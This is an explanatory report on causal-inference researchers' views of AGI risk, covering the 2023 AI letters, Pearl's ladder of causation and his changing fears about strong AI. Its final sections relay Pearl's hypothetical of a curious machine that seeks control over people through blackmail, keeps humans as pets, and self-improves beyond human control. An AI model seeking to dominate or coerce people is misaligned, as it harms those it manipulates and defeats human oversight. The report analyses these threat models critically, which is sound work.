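# What leaders in causal inference and statistical learning say about AGI and human extinction

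## The scientists, the two 2023 letters and the terms in dispute

Judea Pearl, Michael I. Jordan, Leslie Valiant and Pedro Domingos are computer scientists who developed much of the theory of how machines reason under uncertainty and learn from data. All four have criticised the way people discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. But they disagree on whether such a system is possible, whether it would be dangerous, and whether the question deserves the attention it gets. That attention grew sharply in 2023, when two open letters, in March and May, brought the idea that AI might lead to human extinction to a general audience.

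### Four research traditions and deep learning

Most of today's prominent AI systems are built with deep learning. Engineers stack many layers of simple numerical units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the weights) until the network's outputs fit a very large set of examples. Nobody tells the network which quantities in the world matter. The trained network works well, but its weights, which often number in the billions, are hard for anyone to interpret.

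Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a very different tool in the 1980s, the Bayesian network. It is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable (rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement) and each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. Each node carries a small table of its own probabilities given its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

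P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Listing the probability of every combination of thirty yes-or-no variables takes more than a billion numbers, but a Bayesian network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 240. Somebody usually has to name the variables in advance, which a deep network does not require, but a person can trace how the Bayesian network reached its answer.

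The arrows in such a diagram need not stand for causes, but Pearl worked out what follows if they do. This made him a central figure in causal inference, the study of when data can show what would happen if someone acted. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) is high, while P(storm | do(needle low)) is the ordinary chance of a storm. Getting the second quantity from the first takes assumptions about what causes what, and people can use ordinary deep learning without stating any. Pearl's "ladder of causation" ranks questions about the effects of actions above questions about prediction. He won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. He believes that machines with human-level reasoning, which he calls strong AI, are possible and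 that people may lose control of them.

Statistical machine learning treats learning as estimation. A researcher writes down a family of probability models, fits it to data, and asks how large the error is likely to be for a given amount of data and computing time. Jordan, who spent most of his career at the University of California, Berkeley, did much to shape this approach. One of his main contributions was to variational inference, which replaces a sum too large to compute with a search for the closest simple approximation. Deep learning is a branch of the same subject, and Jordan worked on neural networks in the 1980s, so the two approaches differ mainly in their priorities. Deep learning has advanced largely by scaling up whatever raised accuracy, and explanations have come later or not at all, whereas a statistician wants to know the error before trusting the estimate. Jordan thinks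 AGI is the wrong goal for the field and would rather build systems that meet the needs of many people and markets than systems that imitate one mind.

Valiant, of Harvard, asked in 1984 when learning is possible. His answer applies to every method, including deep networks, and founded computational learning theory. In his definition, called "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, someone picks a tolerable error ε and a tolerable chance of failure δ. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule that is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. To keep learning feasible, the number of examples and computing steps must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Researchers mostly judge deep learning, a family of methods, by its results, whereas his theory concerns what can be guaranteed. Valiant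 won the 2010 Turing Award. He regards the human capacity to learn and take instruction as a form of computation that machines could in principle also have.

Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, developed Markov logic with Matthew Richardson. It attaches a weight to each logical rule, so that a world that breaks a rule is less probable instead of impossible. He later wrote for general readers about the search for a single algorithm that could learn anything. He expects a great deal from AI, and he mocks both the fear of extinction and the pause letter.

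### What the disputed terms mean

A large language model is a deep network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text (a word or part of one) from everything before it. Given a text x₁, …, x_T, the training algorithm adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity small:

−(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

In words, the model loses points whenever it gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies and, increasingly, on problems whose solutions a program can check. "It only predicts text" is therefore a fair description of only the first stage of training, and it leaves open what happens inside the network. Sara Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, held that these models predict text from patterns and not from understanding. The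 training task supports the claim about patterns, but the claim about understanding needs separate evidence, because the formula doesn't rule out that predicting text well requires some internal picture of what the text is about.

AGI has no agreed definition. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March letter, used the term in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) for systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, gave Shani Murray (2023) a looser description: the human ability to behave intelligently across a large number of tasks and modalities. He thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was rapidly approaching that standard. A system could meet Baldi's description and still fall well short of the institute's, so anyone who claims that AGI is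 near, or impossible, has to specify which definition they mean. The institute saw no natural law that would prevent AGI and assumed it was possible, but conceded that it might be wrong.

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field often call it "p(doom)". It is a degree of belief, since no record of past cases exists from which to count a frequency, and it means little without a time limit and a description of the event. One common way to reach a figure is to multiply a chain of conditional probabilities:

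P(catastrophe) = P(AGI by some date) × P(loss of control | AGI) × P(catastrophe | loss of control and AGI)

Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. With invented inputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, the product is 5 percent. The formula covers only one route, so deliberate misuse of AI by people, for instance, would need its own term. It is still useful for sorting critics, because objecting to the first factor is a different argument from objecting to the second, even where both lower the total by the same amount.

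### The March letter and the May statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press a week later. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and others. The other signers did not contribute to the text.

The letter's main demand was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked policymakers for dedicated regulators,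 tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. Since nobody had a measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested in its FAQ that the amount of training computation could serve as a proxy.

The letter listed propaganda and job losses first, then nonhuman minds that might replace people and "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. Someone who thought AGI was a fantasy could therefore sign it in good conscience because of the first two worries.

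The May text, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, is a single sentence of 22 words stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (another founder of deep learning) and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader of Meta had signed. The sentence doesn't demand a pause or a law, and it gives no date or probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can sign it as consistently as someone who puts it at 50 percent, since a 1 percent chance would be enough to justify the priority.

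In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than either text and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio also signed this call, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

### Who signed

The report also covers the responses of four other scientists from the same traditions. Daphne Koller co-wrote a standard textbook on probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayesian networks. Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft, brought probability and decision theory into AI systems. Bernhard Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, moved from statistical learning to causal learning. Thomas Dietterich, of Oregon State University, is known for work on combining many learned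 models into one and on making AI robust.

None of these four, and none of Pearl, Jordan, Valiant and Domingos, appears in the *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of roughly 1,300 names from the March letter's first days. This is fairly good evidence that they did not sign in those days, but weak evidence about the following months, because the institute's own count eventually reached 31,810. The early list could also include people who had not signed, because someone shared the letter on social media before its release and, as the institute admitted, people maliciously added false names. Jeremy Kahn (2023), covering the letter for *Fortune* on 29 March, put the total at more than 1,100.

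The May statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, has a more reliable record because its organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Horvitz signed it, and he is the only one of the eight among the several hundred names at the top of the list. The other seven probably did not sign, but this is not certain because the list stayed open to additions.

Some researchers from the same fields did sign, so training in them evidently does not settle the question either way. Hector Geffner, who took his doctorate under Pearl, signed both texts, as did Padhraic Smyth, a statistical machine learning researcher at Irvine. Bengio himself was once a postdoctoral researcher with Jordan. The May list also includes David McAllester, who extended Valiant's framework with PAC-Bayesian bounds, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, another learning theorist.

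We can't infer much about someone's fears from a missing signature, either. Murray asked several computer scientists at Irvine about the March letter. Smyth had signed because researchers can write down the mathematics by which a model learns but lack the tools to find out what the finished model can do. His colleague Sameer Singh thought much the same about the models and worried that their rapid adoption could lead to "catastrophic consequences". He did not sign because he thought the letter offered too little on concrete dangers and workable plans. He feared that people would use models for critical tasks because they seem intelligent enough, even though they are not reliable enough.

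A signature on the March letter does not show that the signer feared extinction. Later in 2023 two young MIT researchers interviewed or sent questionnaires to 37 of the experts who had signed. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. All 37 agreed that companies were deploying advanced AI too fast and that this could be very dangerous. Some had signed to give developers who wanted to slow down an excuse to do so, and others to hurry regulators or correct the public's picture of the technology. Their worries included convincing falsehoods, rapid job losses and the power of a few large companies. A sample this small can't establish what share of the more than 30,000 signers felt this way, and people who agree to an interview may not be typical, but the answers do show that some signed for reasons other than fear of extinction. The May signatures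 come closer to showing that fear, because the sentence includes the word "extinction", but it gives no probability.

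## The ladder of causation and the claim that curve fitting cannot climb it

Pearl's missing signature is weak evidence of what he thinks, but he has published a mathematical argument about what machines can learn from data. Its popular form, that deep learning is "just curve fitting", spread widely in 2018. Curve fitting means adjusting a function's parameters until it reproduces the patterns in a set of data. Pearl held that a machine could do this perfectly and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone intervened, or to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. He revised part of this view after ChatGPT appeared. The mathematics is still correct, but it proves less about learning machines than the slogan suggests.

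### Structural causal models and the three rungs

Pearl's basic tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations for how other variables and chance produce the value of each variable. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a combination of four things:

- background variables U, which depend only on factors outside the model
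- the variables V that the model explains
- one function for each variable in V
- a probability distribution over the background variables

Each function has the form

vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its parents) and uᵢ for its background factors. The arrow is an assignment, as in a computer program: work out the right-hand side and store the result on the left. An equals sign would not do, because you can rearrange an equation to solve for either side. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl complained that ordinary algebra therefore has no way to express that the storm moves the barometer and not the other way around.

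Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented hospital. A quarter of its patients have a natural resistance to a dangerous disease. Of these, 95 percent also have high blood pressure, and no other patient does. Doctors give a drug to 90 percent of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10 percent of the rest. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Since we know the whole model, we can answer a question on each rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

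The bottom rung is association, or seeing. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of whether a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The answer has the form P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold. In the hospital, 74 percent of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not take it, so the drug looks very effective.

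The middle rung is intervention, or doing, which covers questions such as what will happen to sales if we double the price. Old sales records may mislead, because whatever led the shop to raise prices in the past may also have affected demand. The answer has the form P(y | do(x)), where Pearl's do-operator means that we replace the equation for X with the constant x, leave the other equations and the background probabilities unchanged, and recalculate. In the hospital model, if we give everyone the drug, only the resistant quarter survive. If we give it to nobody, survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40 percent, so the drug lowers survival on average. The records looked good because the doctors gave the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and nearly three quarters of the treated patients were resistant, which is the group it helps.

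A randomised trial carries out the same operation physically, since a coin flip replaces the doctor's decision. But the operator also makes sense where no trial is possible. Pearl gave the effect of blood pressure on mortality as an example in *Judea Pearl*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from about 2019. Nobody can change a patient's blood pressure and nothing else, but a researcher with a model can make exactly that change in the model.

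The top rung is the counterfactual, or imagining. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a question about one case whose outcome we already know. We write the answer as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. To compute it, we use the known outcome to work out which background factors this case probably had, replace the equation for X, and recalculate Y with the same background factors. For instance, the drug saves only resistant patients, and only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died were resistant, so it would have saved about 2 percent of them. It would have killed about 89 percent of the untreated patients who survived. The doctors in this story were choosing well, since 44 percent of all patients survive under their practice, more than if everyone or no one took the drug.

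### Two models that no amount of watching can tell apart

Those answers all came from a complete model, which scientists and learning machines rarely have. The ladder matters when we have only data from one of its lower rungs.

In model A, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. In model B, Y is the fair coin, and X copies Y with probability 0.9. Someone who only watches will see the following frequencies:

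| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The table is the same for both models, because 0.5 × 0.9 is 0.45 whichever variable comes first. Now suppose someone forces X to be 1. In model A, Y still copies X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. In model B, the equation for Y does not contain X, so Y remains a fair coin and the probability is 0.5.

A billion more observations would only estimate the four numbers in the table more precisely, and both models already agree on those. A larger network or a longer training run would not help either. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this kind of limit does not depend on computing resources.

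The table does limit the probability that Y would be 1 if we forced X to be 1. In 45 percent of cases X and Y are both 1, and forcing X to be 1 changes nothing in those cases, so the probability is at least 0.45. In another 5 percent X is 1 and Y is 0, and forcing X changes nothing there either, so the probability is at most 0.95. But this range is wide enough to include both 0.9 and 0.5.

To choose between A and B, we need an experiment or some knowledge from outside the table. Knowing which event comes first is not enough, because a rooster crows before sunrise without causing it. Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie used the rooster in a *Wall Street Journal* essay in May 2018, shortly after publishing *The Book of Why*. They wrote that machine-learning programs could not determine whether the crowing makes the sun rise or the other way around (Pearl and Mackenzie 2018).

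### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

An experiment can distinguish A from B, but some pairs of models give the same results in every experiment. Suppose X is a treatment that doctors assign by flipping a fair coin, U is another fair coin that nobody can see, and Y is 1 if the patient survives. In model C, Y = U. In model D, Y = X XOR U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

| Patient type | C, untreated | C, treated | D, untreated | D, treated |
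|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| U = 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive, so a trial of any size will show no average effect of the treatment. If someone could force Y to a value, X would still, in both models, be equally likely to take either of its values.

A patient who took the treatment and survived has X = 1 and Y = 1. In model C this patient must have U = 1 and would also have survived without treatment. In model D the patient must have U = 0, because 1 XOR 0 is 1, and would have died without treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical pair of models to ask about a treated patient who died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment caused the death. Pearl notes that civil courts decide this sort of question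 when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action.

A larger trial does not help because no patient is in both arms at once. If researchers could measure U, a trial that reported results separately for each type of patient would settle the question.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

These two pairs of models are small and hand-picked, but Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such ties are the normal case.

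They say that a rung "collapses" onto the one below it when the lower rung determines the higher one. For a given model, rung two collapses onto rung one if every other model that matches the given model on passive observations also matches it on all experiments. Rung three collapses onto rung two if every other model that matches the given model on all experiments also matches it on all counterfactuals. The causal hierarchy theorem is that the rungs almost never collapse.

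"Almost never" here means with probability zero. For a fixed, finite set of variables, each with finitely many values and with no causal loops among them, every model yields a long list of probabilities for counterfactual events, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible models fill a region of a high-dimensional space. The points where any rung collapses take up zero volume in that region, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over it has zero probability of having a collapse.

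The proof starts with any model and builds a rival to it. For the lower gap, the rival usually has a single hidden cause that sets all the variables at once, so no visible variable affects any other, yet the frequencies stay the same. Such a rival always exists, so the facts on rung one never settle every question on rung two. For the upper gap, the proof takes two settings of the background variables that lead to different responses and swaps the responses in a small share of cases. This changes the facts about individual cases but not the averages that an experiment measures. The upper gap has exceptions. If we raise the 0.9 in model A to 1, so that Y always equals X, an experiment will show Y following X every time, which also settles the counterfactuals.

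Answering a question on one rung therefore requires knowledge from that rung or a higher one. Researchers outside Pearl's school make a similar point. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), which compares three frameworks for the subject, starts from the premise that predicting the effects of interventions requires assumptions that purely associational analysis does not.

It is easy to read more into the theorem than it contains. It concerns information and applies to a human statistician as much as to a neural network. Bareinboim and colleagues state that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, and much of their field consists of ways to combine passive data with a modest amount of prior knowledge. The hospital shows how this works. Suppose that a researcher has only the hospital's records, but knows that the doctors decide by blood pressure and by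 nothing else that bears on survival. She can then compare patients who have the same blood pressure and weight the results by how common each group is:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) P(Z=z)

Here Z is 1 for high blood pressure and 0 otherwise. Patients with high blood pressure make up 23.75 percent of the hospital, and all of those who were treated survived. The other 76.25 percent don't have it, and about 1.6 percent of those who were treated survived. Weighting each survival rate by its group's share of the hospital gives 0.2375 + 0.0125, or 0.25, which is the true effect of giving everyone the drug. She has climbed a rung without running an experiment, but she needed to know how the doctors decide. Pearl warns that in the simplest diagram of this kind the data cannot confirm or refute the assumptions on which the answer depends.

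Some methods need even less. Given the general assumption that variables don't become independent by coincidence, algorithms can often recover parts of the causal diagram from passive data. The theorem also doesn't rule out correct guesses, whether lucky or well-founded. A learner that always chose the simpler mechanism might be right most of the time if simple mechanisms happen to be more common, although nothing in its data would justify the choice. Neural networks have built-in leanings of this sort, and Pearl thinks people do too, since he believes we are born with a causal template. The theorem also guarantees only that some questions on a higher rung stay open.

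So the theorem alone does not show that deep learning can't handle cause and effect. That conclusion also requires assuming that the system receives only passive observations of the variables in question and has nothing useful about causes built in.

### "Just curve fitting"

Pearl supplied that premise in his January 2018 paper, where he wrote that current learning systems operate "almost exclusively" in a statistical mode. He knew that researchers disliked the comparison of deep learning to textbook curve fitting. One of their replies was that a curve fitter tries to maximise fit, whereas deep learning tries to avoid overfitting, which means learning the noise in the data along with the pattern. Pearl answered that the choice of goal makes no difference, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside them stays on the bottom rung.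 Models A and B show why he was right, since we cannot distinguish them by any score computed from a list of X and Y values.

He was blunter in an interview that May with Quanta Magazine, which quoted him as saying that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". He called the insufficiency of associations "a mathematical fact, not opinion". He is right about that, but the claim that all of deep learning works from associations is about engineering practice, which could change. In the same interview he said he was very impressed by machine learning, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems, but he was concerned about what would come next. He expected people to program models of reality into machines first, perhaps within ten years, and machines to propose and refine such models themselves later.

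In March 2019 Pearl, in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, repeated that purely statistical systems cannot even articulate causal questions, let alone answer them. His favourite illustration was a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. Anyone who knows the chain of command can see that if the first rifleman had refused, the second would have killed the prisoner anyway. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview Pearl imagined a robot that watches 200 such cases. It sees either the order, the shots and the death together or none of them, so it cannot work out who obeys whom. He agreed that the robot could learn this if it were able to interfere, and that an accident, such as a rifleman falling ill, might do instead. So even in his own example the obstacle is the data the robot gets,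 and better data could overcome it.

Many people in machine learning thought Pearl had gone too far. Ferenc Huszár's (2018) blog post *ML beyond Curve Fitting* explains Pearl's methods with some enthusiasm but calls his curve-fitting charge an overstatement that "conveniently ignores" reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning is at "level one and three-fourths"

In reinforcement learning, a system chooses actions, receives rewards and adjusts its choices to get more reward. Because the system sets the action, it collects experimental data and can find out whether one action works better than another, just as a trial finds out whether a drug works. Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning on the second rung in their summary of the ladder. Pearl's January 2018 paper already allowed that planning programs learn about interventions by trying out actions, so Huszár's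 objection applies more strongly to the interview than to the paper.

Five years later, Mackenzie asked Pearl in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) whether reinforcement learning lets a machine understand the second rung. Pearl said yes, but then put it at "level one and three-fourths". He gave two reasons. A program that has played many games of chess may know that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can infer nothing about a third move it hasn't tried. It also cannot combine interventions to predict what will happen if it does both A and B.

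A small example shows what Pearl meant by combining. Suppose that each of two medicines cures an illness when taken alone. In one possible world, taking both also cures it. In another, the two together are poisonous and the patient does not recover. A learner that has tried each medicine only alone has seen the same results in both worlds, so it has no basis for predicting what the combination does. Full knowledge of rung two would include the result of every possible intervention, in every combination, and no real learner has tried them all. The missing quarter in Pearl's figure consists of the interventions that the learner has not tried, and someone with a causal model can often predict their results.

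Pearl's chess example is weaker than his general point. Most chess programs have the rules of the game, which are a complete causal model of it. The rules determine what any move does to the board, so a program can look ahead even to moves it has never tried. Pearl's claim fits systems that only store how well each action has worked in the past. Even among those, a system that uses a neural network can estimate the value of an untried move from its resemblance to moves it has tried. These estimates are often good but not guaranteed, so "cannot infer anything" is too strong, while "cannot be sure" would be fair.

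### What ChatGPT changed

Pearl conceded much more in the same 2023 interview. When Mackenzie asked for his first reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, he said that he had been forced to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions. He had not considered that text might contain causal information, which a program can cite without experiencing the underlying events. Mackenzie asked whether AI programs still worked on the first rung, as their book had said. Pearl replied that this had changed and that "the ladder restrictions do not hold anymore".

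Taken literally, that answer concedes too much. The theorem still holds, but the premise about the data failed. If the table of X and Y values above included the sentence "We set X ourselves, and Y matched it nine times out of ten," any reader would choose model A. A language model fits a curve to sequences of words, as its training formula shows, and it may never leave the bottom rung with respect to words. But many of the sentences it learns from report what happened when somebody did something, or explain why something happened. Its data about medicines or riflemen therefore come from all three rungs.

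Pearl tried the firing squad puzzle on ChatGPT. At first it digressed, telling him that shooting people is dangerous. With more prompting it came closer, and it eventually explained that either soldier's shot was enough to kill the prisoner, an answer he graded A+. This is weak evidence about reasoning in either direction. The puzzle comes from the first chapter of *The Book of Why*, published five years earlier, so the training text may well have included discussions of it. The best answer also relied on information about the soldiers that had come up during the exchange. Pearl did not think that ChatGPT had a causal model. He predicted that it would have to start from scratch on a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculations, but he did not report trying one.

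In 2026 he gave a fuller and more careful version on The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*. Language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", he said, because their input already comes from a higher level. They take in what doctors and reviewers have written about patients who smoke and patients who don't, rather than observing the patients directly, so they work from models of the world that already contain people's assumptions. The output also inherits those writers' biases. Pearl described a language model as a kind of average over a vast number of judgments, and he saw both wisdom and danger in relying on the crowd.

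This also changed one of his older arguments. He used to say that faking intelligence is the same as having it, because it is so hard to fake. The number of possible causal questions grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so a machine could not rely on a stored list of answers and would have to reason. But a language model can, in his words, "steal from the Internet", where people have already done much of the reasoning. He still called the technology immensely useful as a bottom-rung tool for estimating the properties of a distribution from a limited sample, a problem he considers very hard.

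Pearl now proposes a test in which a system gets raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, along with some experiments to run, and must act as an automated scientist without access to articles on the internet. He thinks today's language models would fail. He offered no experiment to support this, and the test is severe, because few human scientists would get far without having read anything. Pearl would reply that a baby in a crib finds out which toys make a noise by playing with them, without having read anything.

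A more serious difficulty is that, in the same interview, he called the way language models summarise all this human knowledge a mystery that nobody has been able to decode. If nobody knows how they do it, he can't know that they only summarise. He also praised world models, internal representations from which a system can derive answers when it needs them, as a very compact code that saves storing every question and answer. Such a code might also help a network that has to reproduce trillions of human judgments with a limited number of weights. The ladder doesn't show whether networks have learned one, so finding out requires experiments on the models themselves.

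The interviewer also asked Pearl whether a fleet of robots could supply some of what is missing by running experiments more or less at random and feeding the results back into a shared language model. Pearl said "Sure," but added that he would still want to know how people do it.

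## Judea Pearl's view that strong AI is possible and may escape human control

Pearl guesses that human intelligence depends on an inborn curiosity that monkeys lack. He thinks a generally intelligent machine would need the same curiosity and might try to control us. In 2018 he expected causal reasoning to make machines moral, but by 2026 he could not imagine a design that would guarantee our survival.

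### From moral robots to a dominating species

In the last chapter of *The Book of Why* (2018), *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, Pearl asks whether strong AI is a Pandora's box and answers no. He writes that we have not yet made machines that think, but that we can, we will and we should, because we can also make machines that tell good from evil at least as reliably as people do.

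His reasoning starts from regret. A strong AI should understand the sentence "I should have acted differently", which is a counterfactual and belongs on the top rung of the ladder. Suppose that the machine did x and the outcome was y. Its regret at not having done x′ is

E[u(Y_x′) | X = x, Y = y] − u(y)

where u is the value that the machine puts on each outcome. Pearl argued that once a machine can reflect on its own actions in this way, empathy and fairness follow, because they use the same computation with another agent added. He rejected fixed rules like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's ban on harming people, because such rules always run into contradictions. Instead, he wanted to give machines empathy, foresight and self-restraint and let them make their own decisions. Fears of an apocalypse would then "recede into irrelevance".

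The weak step is from regret to morality. The u in the formula is the machine's own, so a blackmailer whose victim goes to the police can also feel regret, for having been careless. Empathy has the same problem if it only means working out what somebody else feels, because a con artist can use that as well as a friend can. Pearl had already told Quanta Magazine in May 2018 that robots would "absolutely" have free will, and that we would know a robot was capable of evil when it consistently ignored the software that maintains norms of behaviour. He offered this as a way to recognise evil and did not discuss how to prevent it.

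He changed his mind soon afterwards. Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on its letter, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people may be unable to control machines more intelligent than themselves. Pearl's endorsement says that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". People write endorsements to help sell books, but this one came more than two years before ChatGPT, so the chatbot's success probably did not first prompt his worry.

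Pearl told Mackenzie in 2023, "I used to feel safe about AI." He had compared intelligent machines to teenagers, who think faster than their parents. Education usually works on teenagers, but occasionally it fails and the world gets a Putin. He now expected machines to be a hundred million times faster than us, with access to far more knowledge, and he did not know how to begin to talk about controlling them. In 2018 he had pointed to the safety practices for recombinant DNA that biologists agreed on at Asilomar in 1975, which had lasted four decades. When Mackenzie asked in 2023 about giving machines ethics in time, Pearl said that you could form a committee, but he didn't know what it would do.

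Mackenzie reminded Pearl of the idea of regret. Pearl still expected AGI to have regret and a sense of responsibility, but he no longer trusted them as safeguards. However well we programmed them, he said, the new species might decide it wanted to dominate the world. He had just described scientific progress as trying small changes to a theory, as Einstein did with Newton's physics, and he thought world domination could be one of these changes. The machine might try it, find it fun and "pursue it with vigor".

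Five years earlier, Pearl had found the same mechanism reassuring. In the 2018 chapter, children know what they are supposed to do, playfully do something else and keep a record of what happens. They become morally responsible when they start to adjust their own software. In the interview, playful disobedience leads to conquest instead. The difference is probably that parents can stop a child whose experiment goes badly, whereas nobody may be able to stop a machine far more capable than they are.

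Pearl's historical example is the Neanderthals, whom he says we extinguished, but the example is weaker than he suggests. Researchers still disagree about how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to their disappearance, and climate, small populations and interbreeding may all have played a part. Our ancestors also competed with them for food and land, which a machine need not do.

In January 2026 Pearl went further in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris on the Making Sense podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026). Harris asked about the mathematician I. J. Good's old fear that an intelligent machine could keep improving itself and escape our control. Pearl took it seriously and saw no computational impediment to this "horrifying dream". He thought such a machine might acquire free will, consciousness and a desire to play around with people. Later, after dismissing other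 people's percentage estimates, he added that there was no theoretical impediment to creating a dominating species. The episode's transcript is machine-made and garbles several names, so its gist is more reliable than its wording.

Both statements are about what is possible. They count against the claim that people cannot lose control of a machine, but they do not show how likely or how soon this is, because something no theory forbids may still be very difficult or easy to avoid. Pearl does not think it is close, since he said in the same conversation that language models have not brought AGI much nearer. He is not always gloomy either. On The Peterman Pod he wondered whether a superior robot might turn out to be a just and almighty God, this time a real one, and said the thought had only just occurred to him.

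Pearl may next comment publicly in a revised edition of *The Book of Why* (2026), which Basic Books plans to publish on 20 October with a new preface. The advance description still says the book offers a blueprint for AI that can "take responsibility for its mistakes", but this is a bookseller's text and may not reflect Pearl's current views.

### The robot baby

Pearl gave his reasons for the worry on The Peterman Pod. The interviewer asked about a robot baby that plays with toys at random and passes what it learns to a language model. "That is indeed the danger," Pearl replied. His argument goes like this:

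1. A machine can't have general intelligence unless it is curious, because it has to be able to find out for itself how the world works.
2. Curiosity is a drive to control one's environment. The baby in the crib is restless until it has control over its toys, or the illusion of control.
3. People are part of the machine's environment.
4. So a machine with general intelligence will try to control people.

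In Pearl's scenario, the robot baby sees that some organisms around it act on their own, and it cannot bear this. It has a lot of data about them and understands their fears, so it resorts to blackmail, for instance by threatening to tell a man's wife what he has been thinking. It may turn people into pets or use them for its own needs. Pearl thinks that if we left out its curiosity, we would get something like a monkey, which works for bananas and never wonders how they grow.

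This example also undermines Pearl's hopeful 2018 chapter. The robot baby is good at working out what other people feel. That skill was supposed to lead to fairness, but the baby uses it to find out what will frighten them.

The argument's conclusion is that the machine will try to control people, not that they will go extinct. Whether it succeeds depends on its abilities and its access to data, money and machinery. A machine that keeps people as pets or servants needs them alive, so extinction would require a further reason, such as people resisting control and getting in the way.

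### Does general intelligence need curiosity?

Pearl's claim that AGI needs restlessness is partly a matter of definition. For him, AGI is a creature that "acts like you and me" and has the autonomy we see in human beings. The Future of Life Institute defined AGI by the tasks a system can do, and a system might meet that definition without being restless. Pearl could fairly answer that some tasks, above all science, consist of finding things out, but finding things out doesn't always take a craving. The robot baby in the interviewer's question played at random, and Pearl added "this restlessness" himself. He also didn't object to the fleet of robots that would experiment more or less at random.

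Random experiments are slow, though, so an efficient learner picks the ones that will teach it most. It may want the information only for some other purpose, as when a doctor orders a blood test because the result may change the treatment.

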